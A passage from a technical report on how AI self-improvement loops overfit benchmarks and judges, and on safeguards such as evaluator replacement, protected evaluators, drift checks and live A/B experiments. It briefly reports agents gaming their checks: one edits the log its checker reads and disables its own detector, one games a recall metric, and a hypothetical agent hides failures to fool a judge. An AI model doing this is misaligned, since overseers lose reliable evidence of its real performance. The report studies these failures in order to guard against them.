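Small batches are the most immediate limit. Wang and colleagues, who built the harness-evolution method VERSE, drew their training and validation tasks from 593 that SWE-rebench had released over 14 months, or about 42 a month. For a system that solves 40% of tasks, a score on 42 tasks has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Detecting an 8-point contamination effect takes about 600 tasks, which would take more than a year to collect at that rate. By then, some of the tasks would predate the training cutoffs of newer models. The two later batches they used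 as test sets had over 100 tasks each, but different mixes of programming languages.

LiveBench deliberately replaces the tasks that models find easiest, so an unchanged model's score should tend to fall over time. The mix of subjects can change too, and a single overall score doesn't show either change. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, counted 21 datasets in seven categories on LiveBench, compared with 18 tasks in six categories in the original LiveBench paper.

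Using newer tasks also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer. SWE-rebench builds each task from a fix that developers have already merged, so the solution is public before the task exists. Testers must still block the agent's access to the solution and check whether copies remain in the project's history.

Monthly rotation may be frequent enough for a company that releases a model every few months, but a self-improvement loop can overfit to a test much faster. A loop that tries 50 candidates a day scores about 1,500 a month. If every score goes back to the loop, monthly rotation does little to limit overfitting before the next batch of tasks arrives. Replacing tasks after a set number of returned scores would match the rate of overfitting more closely.

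Choosing new tasks according to what current models get wrong also has a theoretical limit. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies a process in which people look for examples that defeat the latest model, add them to the data, and train the next model on the result. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that wrong or disputed labels make the problem worse. A more complicated design, in which several such processes feed into one another, guarantees more progress but takes considerably more work. The theorems are more relevant to a loop that keeps training on its own latest failures than to benchmarks that only add tasks by date, which they don't cover.

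Rotating tasks by difficulty carries a risk similar to the one they describe for labels. Suppose 5% of newly written tasks are broken and impossible to pass. If the best system solves 80% of the sound tasks, 21% of the tasks it fails are broken. If it solves 95% of the sound tasks, that share rises to 51%. A benchmark maker who keeps only the tasks that the best system fails will therefore end up with a growing share of broken tasks as systems improve, unless someone checks each task before adding it to the set.

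## Safeguards inside the improvement loop

Fresh test tasks can reveal that a score was misleading, but by then the loop may have built dozens of versions on it. While the loop is running, developers can also replace an evaluator when high scores become too easy to get, test edits before they are adopted, prevent the system from accessing the evaluator, and check regularly that the evaluator's scores still track the intended goal.

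### Replacing the evaluator during the search

A search with a single fixed judge can run out of useful feedback. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research papers for a model reviewer to accept or reject. In a run where the reviewer never changed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones.

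Their system lets the evaluators improve along with the agents they grade. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators for their work, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in periods:

1. The control program freezes one evaluator, which grades every agent until the next checkpoint.
2. The search keeps producing new workspaces, whose evaluators become challengers. The control program scores them on an anchor set, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as papers with known conference decisions.
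3. At the checkpoint, the best challenger replaces the current evaluator only if its anchor score is higher. A tie changes nothing.
4. After a replacement, the control program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores from fixed tests.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution over the evaluator's plausible accuracy. An evaluator with 8 right answers out of 10 scores about 0.53, and one with 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73, so a challenger can't win on a few lucky answers.

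Deleting the old scores matters because a pass from a lenient judge is weaker evidence of quality than a pass from a strict one. In a control run that kept the old scores, each new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents, and replacements eventually stopped. Deletion means the new evaluator has to regrade old work, so checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which keeps total regrading below about twice the evaluation budget.

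### What the error bound guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the whole anchor set, and suppose every candidate's estimated score is within η of its exact one. If the control program picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ max Q(e) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The new evaluator can therefore be at most 2η worse than either the best candidate or the evaluator it replaces. The factor of two arises because the winner's estimate may be η too high while the best candidate's is η too low. With η at 3 points, each replacement in a series could lower Q by up to 6 points. If the control program scores every candidate exactly on the full anchor set, the loss disappears and each replacement raises Q.

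The bound covers only the anchor set, so it doesn't guarantee that an evaluator with a better anchor score is better at judging what the agents currently produce. In an experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, it mostly wasn't. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it saw, although the anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.36. Only the final reviewer, which scored 0.48, told failing patches from passing ones to a useful degree. It accepted 21% of the failing patches and 35% of the passing ones, so it also rejected most of the correct work.

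### Results in coding and paper writing

The best coding agent from the DeepSWE search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Each result comes from a single search, and chance could easily produce a gap of two tasks.

The result is also hard to attribute to the code reviewers. The search wrote the winning agent after only three replacements, when, according to Iacob and colleagues, the reviewers were giving the search almost no signal. Later reviewers may have influenced which agent the search picked. Another possible explanation is that improving the reviewer also improved the coder, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both.

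In paper writing, four model reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers by the system's writer and 21.8% of those by the baseline's writer, at a similar search cost. No human judged any of these papers. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the system's writer, but the gap remains without that reviewer, at 42.0% against 25.7%. The reviewers also hardly agree with each other, which is a larger problem. Of 100 papers by the best writer, one reviewer accepted 5 and another accepted 86.

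In proof writing, the best prover's lead over a hand-built system disappeared when the grader that had evolved alongside the prover was left out. With all three model graders, the prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and the hand-built system scored 4.07. Without that grader, they scored 4.03 and 4.08. In an accompanying article on the project's first version, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call the results early and say they come from short searches.

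They also tried to correct a bias in the baseline's reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. After a reviewer was replaced, the control program collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and gave challengers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, while its accuracy on the human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%. But equal rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and the method treats every collected AI-written paper as deserving rejection.

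### Reusing the anchor set

An anchor set becomes less reliable with reuse, like any other validation set, because the control program keeps choosing evaluators by their scores on it. The DeepSWE archive held 82 workspaces, and the anchor set for their code reviewers had 114 labelled patches. Suppose 82 reviewers each had a true accuracy of 80% and judged all 114 patches. The standard deviation of a score would be 3.7 percentage points, and the highest score would be about 9 points above the true accuracy by chance. The cautious scoring rule wouldn't prevent this, because it lowers all the scores by about the same amount. The real effect is probably smaller, because reviewers that share most of their code have similar chance errors in their scores.

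Iacob and colleagues limit the damage by never showing the meta-agent any validation results, so it can't write a reviewer to suit particular anchor examples. Developers can also keep a second set of labelled examples that they never use to decide whether to replace an evaluator. If a new evaluator's lead over the old one is smaller on that second set, part of its original lead was due to luck.

A second set of examples from the same source won't reveal that the first is out of date. The DeepSWE anchor patches came from three models, none of which wrote patches in the search. A second set would also miss errors in the labels, and conference decisions are a noisy standard for good research. Iacob and colleagues point out that the anchor limits what evaluators can learn, because a replacement evaluator has to score better on what the anchor already measures.

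### Testing edits before submitting them

In most harness searches, the model that edits the harness (the optimiser) gets no feedback on an edit until the next full evaluation. VERSE lets the optimiser try a draft edit on a few training tasks first. The optimiser can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds, so a mistaken lesson could affect all its later edits.

Wang and colleagues designed VERSE after a smaller study on SWE-rebench, in which the optimiser could run a draft on one task at a time. Each of the four scores in the table comes from a separate search and is the average of three runs on 108 test tasks.

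| Optimiser | Without draft tests | With draft tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 39.20% | 39.81% |
| Rewrites its own tools and notes | 31.79% | 41.05% |

The gap between 31.79% and 41.05% overstates the benefit of testing drafts. In the search without draft tests, no evolved harness beat the starting one on the validation tasks, so 31.79% is the starting harness's own score. The same harness scored 33.95% in another measurement. For the fixed optimiser, draft tests added only 0.6 points. Each score comes from only one search, so the results suggest at most that an optimiser that rewrites itself may need draft tests more than a fixed one.

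The full version of VERSE can run a draft on up to three tasks, and counts a task as fixed only if the draft passes twice. If a useless edit has a 30% chance of passing a task by luck, it has a 9% chance of passing twice. The optimiser can also replay a recorded failure with one step changed to see whether that step caused it. None of these checks can block an edit, so the optimiser may still submit a draft that failed.

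Testing drafts is worthwhile because edits often fail to fix the tasks they target. In the logs of 18 searches, only about one in ten of the tasks that the optimiser predicted an edit would fix passed in the next round. The edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. When a test showed that a draft had fixed none of its targets, optimisers that could rewrite themselves revised the draft in 30 of 38 cases, and those that could not did so in 42 of 74.

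With self-rewriting, VERSE improved the selected harness for all four search methods that Wang and colleagues added it to, by 1 to 5 points on the 108 tasks and 1 to 10 points on 107 newer ones. These gains can't all be credited to the draft tests, because VERSE also adds reports on the causes of failures. In one comparison with a fixed optimiser, removing the draft tests lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The draft tests also use the same evaluator as the search, so an edit that exploits a faulty test will pass both times.

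### Limiting what validation feedback reveals

VERSE's optimiser can overfit the validation tasks through the summary of results it gets after each round. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Suppose there are m validation tasks and T rounds, the control program measures each version at most R times, and the feedback over the whole search could take |F| different values. With probability at least 1 − δ, every validation score is then within

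√( ( ln |F| + ln(2R(T + 1)/δ) ) / (2m) )

of its true value. The table applies this to six rounds, two measurements per version and 95% confidence.

| Feedback after each round | Margin with 50 tasks | Margin with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 1.8 points |
| Only whether the score improved | 32 points | 2.3 points |
| The score | 55 points | 5.5 points |
| Every task whose result changed | over 100 points | over 100 points |

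The bound doesn't depend on the length of the optimiser's edits, so developers can let it write any amount of code, provided the feedback is brief. A complete list of changed tasks makes the bound useless for a test set of any size, because the list grows with the test set. VERSE reports up to 30 changed tasks out of 50, so the bound guarantees nothing for its own experiments. However, the bound describes the worst case, and an optimiser is unlikely to extract all the information in the feedback.

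Limiting feedback protects only against overfitting to chance features of the validation tasks. If all tasks of that kind share a flaw, a harness that exploits it also has a high true score on them, so the bound still holds.

### Evaluators that the system can't edit

A system that can edit its own evaluator has an easy way to improve its score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a simple protection from a review pipeline for code written by agents. The program that accepts or rejects a change reads its rules from the base branch, the approved version of the project, and ignores any rules in the proposed change. An agent can therefore propose weaker rules, but they can't apply to the proposal that contains them. If the base branch has no rules, the check fails, because an empty set of rules would accept everything.

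The evidence a checker reads needs the same protection as its rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the tool-use markers changed only the log the checker read. A program outside the agent should therefore run the tools and write the log. VERSE applies part of this idea by running each task in a container without network access and grading it with a frozen copy of the tests.

Isolating the evaluator can't fix a bad scoring rule. For one day, Jarmak's evaluation tool for coding agents rewarded recall, the share of relevant files that an agent returned. An agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire codebase, without touching the evaluator. Jarmak replaced the rule with one that also penalises irrelevant files.

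### Records of every change

When a score rises suspiciously fast, developers need to know which edit raised it and who or what judged the result. The Red Queen Gödel Machine saves each workspace's edits and the meta-agent's transcript, and labels every score with the evaluators it depended on. The control program needs those labels to identify which scores to delete when an evaluator is replaced. Jarmak would also record the version of the judge and its scoring instructions, the pass mark, the output and any human label. Without these details, nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from the system, the judge or a new mix of tasks. A supplier can cause the same confusion by updating the model behind a judge without changing its name.

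Evaluators written as text are fairly easy to review. One of the code reviewers in the Red Queen search acquired the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass". A reader can see at once that this rule makes the reviewer more lenient, and can consider whether that leniency is appropriate.

A record of changes prevents nothing unless someone reads it and can stop the change. It helps less when edits look harmless, and much less when the loop trains the model's weights.

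### Limiting how hard the system searches

Because the true reward can peak while the proxy keeps rising, developers may do better to stop a search early or return to an earlier version. Wang and colleagues keep the harness from the round with the best validation score, even if later rounds followed. In 15 of 18 searches, this harness's test score was at least as high as that of the last round's harness, with a lead of up to 6.8 points. In the other three, it was lower by at most 1.6 points.

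Developers can also set limits in advance on the number of rounds, the number of candidates or the size of each edit. These limits prevent real improvements if the search was still making progress. In the paper-writing experiment, the best writer reached 40.5% acceptance after about five times as much searching as the writer that reached 38.8%. That difference in acceptance is within the margin of error, so stopping earlier would have lost little.

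Limiting the amount of search doesn't prevent shortcuts that are easy to find. The agent that disabled its own detector was only two edits away from the original. Choosing the round with the best validation score doesn't help either when the validation tasks reward the same shortcut, as they did in LiveMath.

### Judges that give fluent failures a pass

A model that judges an agent's work may mistake a confident report for a completed task. In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds on half its tasks, and the judge passes all the successes. The judge also passes 10% of the failures if the agent admits them, but 40% if the agent reports them as successes. The agent therefore scores 55% if it admits all its failures and 70% if it admits none. An improvement loop that uses this score would keep a change that made the agent stop admitting failures, even though the agent solves no more tasks.

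The key measure of a judge is its false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that it passes. A judge can have high overall accuracy even when this rate is high. If 95% of the work is good, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches no defects.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false passes, where a judge accepts failed work, by evolving the judge's instructions on cases with known outcomes. In simulated customer service, for example, the final state of the database shows whether an agent made a booking. On new cases, the judge with evolved instructions had a false-pass rate of 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for a judge with general instructions.

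Quinn and colleagues treat the lower false-pass rate as their main result, and report that the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). But the two judges' verdicts differed in only three cases, all of them failures that the general judge had passed. The lower false-pass rate therefore comes from the same three cases as the improvement in agreement, and is no better established.

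Developers can also test a judge directly before relying on it. Jarmak recommends reversing the order of two answers, comparing a concise answer with a padded one that says the same thing, planting defects in good work, and hiding which model wrote what. If a judge's verdict changes when only the order or length changes, the judge is unreliable and an improvement loop could exploit that. These tests cover only weaknesses someone has thought of, and a long search may find others.

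### Checking for drift

A judge that starts out accurate can become misleading as the system changes. Jarmak advises developers to "watch the relationship, not the rising score". In practice, they keep a fixed sample of expert-labelled work and regularly compare the judge's verdicts with the labels.

Rescoring a fixed sample of old outputs reveals changes in the judge, such as a silent model update, but not whether the system has learned to exploit the judge. If neither the outputs nor the judge change, the result will be the same every time. To detect changes in the system, developers should also keep a fixed set of tasks, run the current version on them, and have experts label the new outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

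The invented figures below show what such a check might find with 200 new outputs from each version.

| Version | Judge's pass rate | Experts' pass rate | Failures that the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% | 55% | 10% (9 of 90) |
| After 10 rounds | 67.5% | 62% | 25% (19 of 76) |
| After 20 rounds | 77% | 60% | 50% (40 of 80) |

By round 20, the judge's score has risen by more than 20 points, but most of the improvement that the experts see comes in the first ten rounds. The experts' pass rate then falls by two points, too little to distinguish from chance with 200 outputs. The increase in false passes is much clearer and is already hard to explain by chance after round 10. Developers who track false passes can stop the search or repair the judge before they have enough evidence to show that quality has stopped improving.

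Error rates for good and bad work are safer to compare over time than the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. The correlation can weaken simply because the current versions are all good and differ little from each other, as happened among the top 1% of candidates in the earlier example with normal error.

Jarmak recommends sampling ordinary cases, borderline cases and cases that the monitoring flagged, because a sample of flagged cases alone can't reveal the failures that every automated check missed. A small random sample may also contain too few defects to measure the detection rate reliably. If 2% of outputs are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Developers can include extra borderline and defective cases, then weight the results to match real use.

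Even a careful drift check can miss harm to a small group of users, like the 2% in the simulated therapy experiment. Experts also can't tell from today's output whether a program will be hard to maintain in two years. If developers use the check to choose between versions, rather than to decide when to stop and investigate, the search starts optimising for the experts' sample as well.

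## Benchmark gains compared with live experiments

An expert who approves a piece of work is only predicting that it will be useful. To find out whether a benchmark gain helps users, developers have to give some users the new version and compare their results with those of similar users on the old one. Search and recommendation companies have run such live experiments alongside offline tests on recorded data for more than fifteen years, so their experience shows how often the two agree.

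### What a confirming experiment needs

Suppose a new harness raises the coding assistant's benchmark score by eight points, and the company wants to know whether customers benefit. If customers choose their own version, the keenest teams will switch first, and they might do better with either version. If the company compares results before and after the release, the difference will include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Randomly assigning the versions avoids both problems. The company should assign whole teams, because a bug introduced by one engineer can affect everyone who works in the same codebase.

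The outcome should be something the system was not optimised for. OpenAI's live experiment on the GPT-4o update did not meet this condition because it relied partly on the ratings that training had begun to reward. The company could count how many of the coding assistant's changes engineers later have to undo or repair, as long as the improvement loop never receives that number.

Live effects are often small, so the groups must be large. To detect a difference δ in a share p of users four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

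n = 16 p(1 − p)/δ²

If 5% of a travel site's visitors book a room, detecting a 1% relative increase (to 5.05%) takes about 3 million visitors per group. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes a 0.2% increase in the number of guests who book and don't cancel as very significant and difficult to achieve. At a 5% booking rate, detecting a 0.2% increase would take about 76 million visitors per group.

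Companies can reduce these numbers by counting only users for whom the two versions behave differently. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that corrects half of the first model's mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so the two differ for only 15% of users. Including the other 85% dilutes the effect to 15% of its size, so excluding them cuts the number of visitors needed by a factor of nearly seven.

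An experiment also has to last long enough to capture long-term effects. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, notes that these can differ substantially from short-term effects because novelty wears off, users tire of a feature, or a change attracts clicks without lasting interest. Schultzberg writes in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that Spotify often handles this by releasing a change to 90% of users after the first experiment and keeping 10% on the old version for several weeks. This split needs about 2.8 times as many users as an even one for the same precision, but fewer of them have to wait for the new version.

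Keeping some users on the version from before the loop started is especially useful for a self-improving system, because a loop that releases a small change every few hours can't run a proper experiment on each one. Developers can compare these users with everyone else to measure the combined effect of all the changes, including small harms that no single experiment would have detected.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

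In a 2019 paper, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez described what the travel site Booking.com had learned from about 150 machine-learning models. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of that paper, quotes their finding that a better model "does not necessarily translate into a gain in [business] value".

The evidence for this comes from a set much smaller than 150. Each data point compares a new model with an existing one that had already proved valuable in a live experiment. The offline measure was how well the models classified or ranked recorded cases, and the live measure was a business outcome such as the share of visitors who book. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between gains on the two measures.

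The number of comparisons is less clear. Data Science Central mentions 23 classifiers and rankers but also "46 pair comparisons". A fragment of the paper in Motohashi's slides refers to 46 models, which suggests 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.49 to 0.33, and 46 pairs would narrow it to about −0.38 to 0.20. A strong positive correlation is therefore unlikely among these models, but a modest one is still possible.

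Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons why a better offline score might not help the business. There may be no more value to gain from improving that part of the site. The old and new models may agree so often that few users see any difference. Very accurate predictions may unsettle people. Finally, the model may have over-optimised a proxy. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical choices reduced bookings.

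Only the last of these is a Goodhart effect, and a weak correlation can't show which one was responsible. Speed also matters. In another Booking.com experiment, making the site about 30% slower reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%. An evolved harness that calls its model 20 times per question could therefore give better answers but serve users worse because it is slower. Booking.com's experimenters recommend measuring the effect of the delay separately by adding a third group for whom the model doesn't run at all.

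### How a useful benchmark can correlate weakly with live results

Companies can't run live experiments on every model they build. *Production Ranking Systems* (2019), a review, reports that new models must first show a significant improvement offline. All the models that reach a live experiment therefore have good offline scores, and comparing them reveals little about how well those scores separate good models from bad ones.

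Consider a travel site that builds many candidate models. Their true effects on bookings average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and correlate at 0.7 with their offline gains. Both are normally distributed. The site runs live experiments only on the top tenth by offline gain, and each experiment measures the effect with a standard error of 0.5%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Models compared | Correlation with true live effects | Correlation with measured live effects |
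|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Top tenth by offline gain | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The live experiments alone would show a correlation of about 0.23 between offline scores and live results, and with only 23 models, the measured correlation would be negative by chance about 15% of the time. Yet the models that reach a live experiment raise bookings by 0.6% on average, while a randomly chosen candidate would make no difference. The offline score had already removed most of the poor models before the live experiments.

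The interval for 23 Booking.com pairs includes both zero and a correlation of 0.23, so we can't tell from the study whether the site's offline scores were useful. The interval for 46 pairs just excludes 0.23. The average live effect of the offline winners is a better guide than the correlation. If winners with large offline gains bring no live gain on average, the benchmark isn't helping, however wide or narrow the range of offline scores. Developers can also include some models with poor offline scores in a live experiment, though this gives a few users a worse service.

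The example assumes normally distributed errors. If the offline test instead had rare but very large errors, the winners' average live effect could be much smaller than 0.6%.

### Where offline and live results agree

Engineers at Etsy, an online marketplace, chose their offline metrics by launching models they knew to be better or worse offline than the existing one and checking which metrics predicted the live results. One metric was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked listing above a random unclicked one. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) reports that offline AUC gains of more than 1% consistently brought significantly more clicks in several rounds of experiments.

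Older results are encouraging too. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) found a strong linear correlation between offline estimates and live click rates. The absolute rates differed because of business rules on the site, but the offline method ranked the algorithms correctly. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) used such estimates to choose a model, and a two-week live experiment confirmed a significant improvement.

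In these three cases, the offline test and the live experiment both concerned clicks. Pinterest's main measure of success was instead how often users saved an image. Its engineers checked several past changes to their ranking model and found that offline scores predicted clicks extremely well, but *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that they had difficulty predicting saves offline. They kept using offline scores as a sanity check and a rough estimate.

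In product search at Amazon, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 36 offline metrics with live ones. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* reports that offline and live metrics agreed on the better of two models up to 97% of the time. That is the highest figure, so a metric chosen without such a study might agree less often. It also measures agreement about which model is better, whereas Booking.com's correlation compares the sizes of the gains, so a metric can usually identify the better model and still be poor at predicting how much that model will help.

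The relationship between offline and live results may vary even between parts of one company's system. Large advertising systems select candidates in stages. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024), offline metrics generally correlated more strongly with live revenue at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage, where several methods propose advertisements in parallel. An improvement in one component may not reach the user if another component overrides it.

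Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, deliberately varied offline scores by using a single model that could trade one objective against another. They gave several groups of shoppers on the German site OTTO different settings of this model. In this large experiment, offline metrics were significantly related to clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. Because all the groups used the same model, differences between architectures could not explain the results.

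Researchers were still cautious about offline tests in 2026. In *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026), engineers used an offline score to develop and choose search models for an online shop, but judged the effect on the business with a two-week experiment that randomly assigned 5% of eligible search traffic to each version. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared offline tests with each other, using sparse and dense records of user behaviour. How well the tests agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the set-up, so some reported differences between recommenders may come from the test as much as from the recommenders.

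The published successes may also make offline metrics look more reliable than they are, because a company that finds its metric useless has less reason to write about it. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, says that researchers often find little or no correlation between offline and live comparisons. Live results are probably harder to predict from language-model benchmarks than from these offline tests, which mostly use records from the same site and the same kind of user. A coding benchmark uses tasks from other people's projects, and its score does not measure how an engineer will phrase a request or what they will do with the answer.

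### Predicting long-term outcomes

Even a good live experiment may end long before the outcome that matters. A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. For a music service that cares whether users are still active in six months, it works like this:

1. In past data, fit a model that predicts six-month activity from behaviour in the first week and facts known beforehand, such as a user's country.
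2. Run an experiment for a week and use the model to predict six-month activity for every user.
3. Subtract the average prediction for users on the old version from the average for those on the new one.

With Y as the long-term outcome, S as the short-term outcomes and X as the earlier facts, the index is

h(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry practice, describes a simpler version called an autosurrogate. An autosurrogate estimates the long-term effect on a metric from the short-term effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

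*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the full method. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, given X. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the past data and the experiment. The third, surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. It requires that, once we know a user's short-term behaviour and the earlier facts, the version they had gives no further information about the long-term outcome.

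Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the button for liking a song to explain how optimisation breaks surrogacy. Users who like songs tend to stay, so likes are a reasonable early sign of retention. But a team can also get more likes by making the button bigger. The figures below are invented.

| | Old button | Bigger button |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like a song | 30% | 50% |
| Six-month retention among those users | 80% | 72% |
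| Six-month retention among other users | 60% | 60% |
| Overall retention predicted from likes | 66% | 70% |
| Actual overall retention | 66% | 66% |

The bigger button led another 20% of users to like a song, but they were no more likely to stay than before. The index treats them the same as users who liked a song before the change, so it predicts a four-point gain in retention that doesn't happen. Surrogacy fails because, among users who like a song, knowing which button they had still helps to predict whether they will stay. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. The article appears on the website of an experimentation tool that Spotify sells, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool.

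Adding more short-term measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect of a change, but it doesn't remove hidden causes that affect both short-term and long-term behaviour, such as how much a person cares about music. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that these hidden causes can make the index overestimate long-term effects, and can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which engagement rises and retention falls. The paper proposes a way to estimate the index despite them.

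The method has done fairly well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with customers' actual revenue over 18 months and found that, after the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of a treatment's effect. The researchers also used the index to choose which customers to treat. Choosing them by revenue in the first one to six months, by contrast, did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The Netflix study tested the index on 200 experiments and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, running more, shorter experiments is worth the loss of reliability.

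These tests cover a single decision, or many separate changes made by people who were mostly trying to improve the service. A self-improvement loop that used the index as its score would favour changes like the bigger button. Schultzberg recommends using proxies to check a change, not to design it, and tracking several that differ from each other. A loop that followed this advice would search for changes without using the index, and would regularly compare the index's predictions with what happened to users who stayed on the old version.

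### Medical advice with and without a clinician

Language models can do well on medical questions without helping the people who consult them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or any source of their own choosing.

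On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Much of this drop occurred because people left out important details in the conversation or failed to pick the right one of a model's several suggestions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

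The participants were acting out scenarios, not seeking help for their own symptoms, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that it did, because exam questions already contain the relevant details.

A study in working clinics had better results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes, and the others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

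The reviewers worked from written records, so the tool may have improved the notes as well as the care. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. Still, the clinicians had examined their patients, recorded the relevant details and could judge whether a warning made sense. The Oxford participants had to do all this without training, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

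## Benchmark gains in software work and AI research

In the Nairobi clinics, a clinician stood between the model's advice and the patient. Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, play a similar role. A patch that passes its tests still has to satisfy the maintainers, reach users in a release and be useful to them. Separate studies of different models and projects provide evidence about each of these steps, but none follows one set of patches from the tests to the users.

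### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they would ordinary pull requests, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The 296 AI patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and addressed 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

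They would have merged only 68% of those human patches. Since the projects had accepted all of them, METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing the models' merge rate by 0.68. The published counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21%, which the adjustment raises to a little over 30%. METR puts the remaining gap at 24 percentage points. So even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

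The 68% figure is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from 18 to 30 points. METR's margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, but they also rejected some that broke other code or did not fix the issue, so passing the tests did not always mean that a patch worked. Test scores and maintainers' decisions also changed separately across models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of issues with a passing patch rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed, because many of the new passing patches had poor code. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number rose only to 63, and most of the improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

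It's less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. But it also favoured them, because METR told the maintainers not to demand that patches include new tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, but METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. With a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly 20%.

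The changes were also small. The human patches averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, where METR's own staff did the reviewing.

### Do developers finish sooner?

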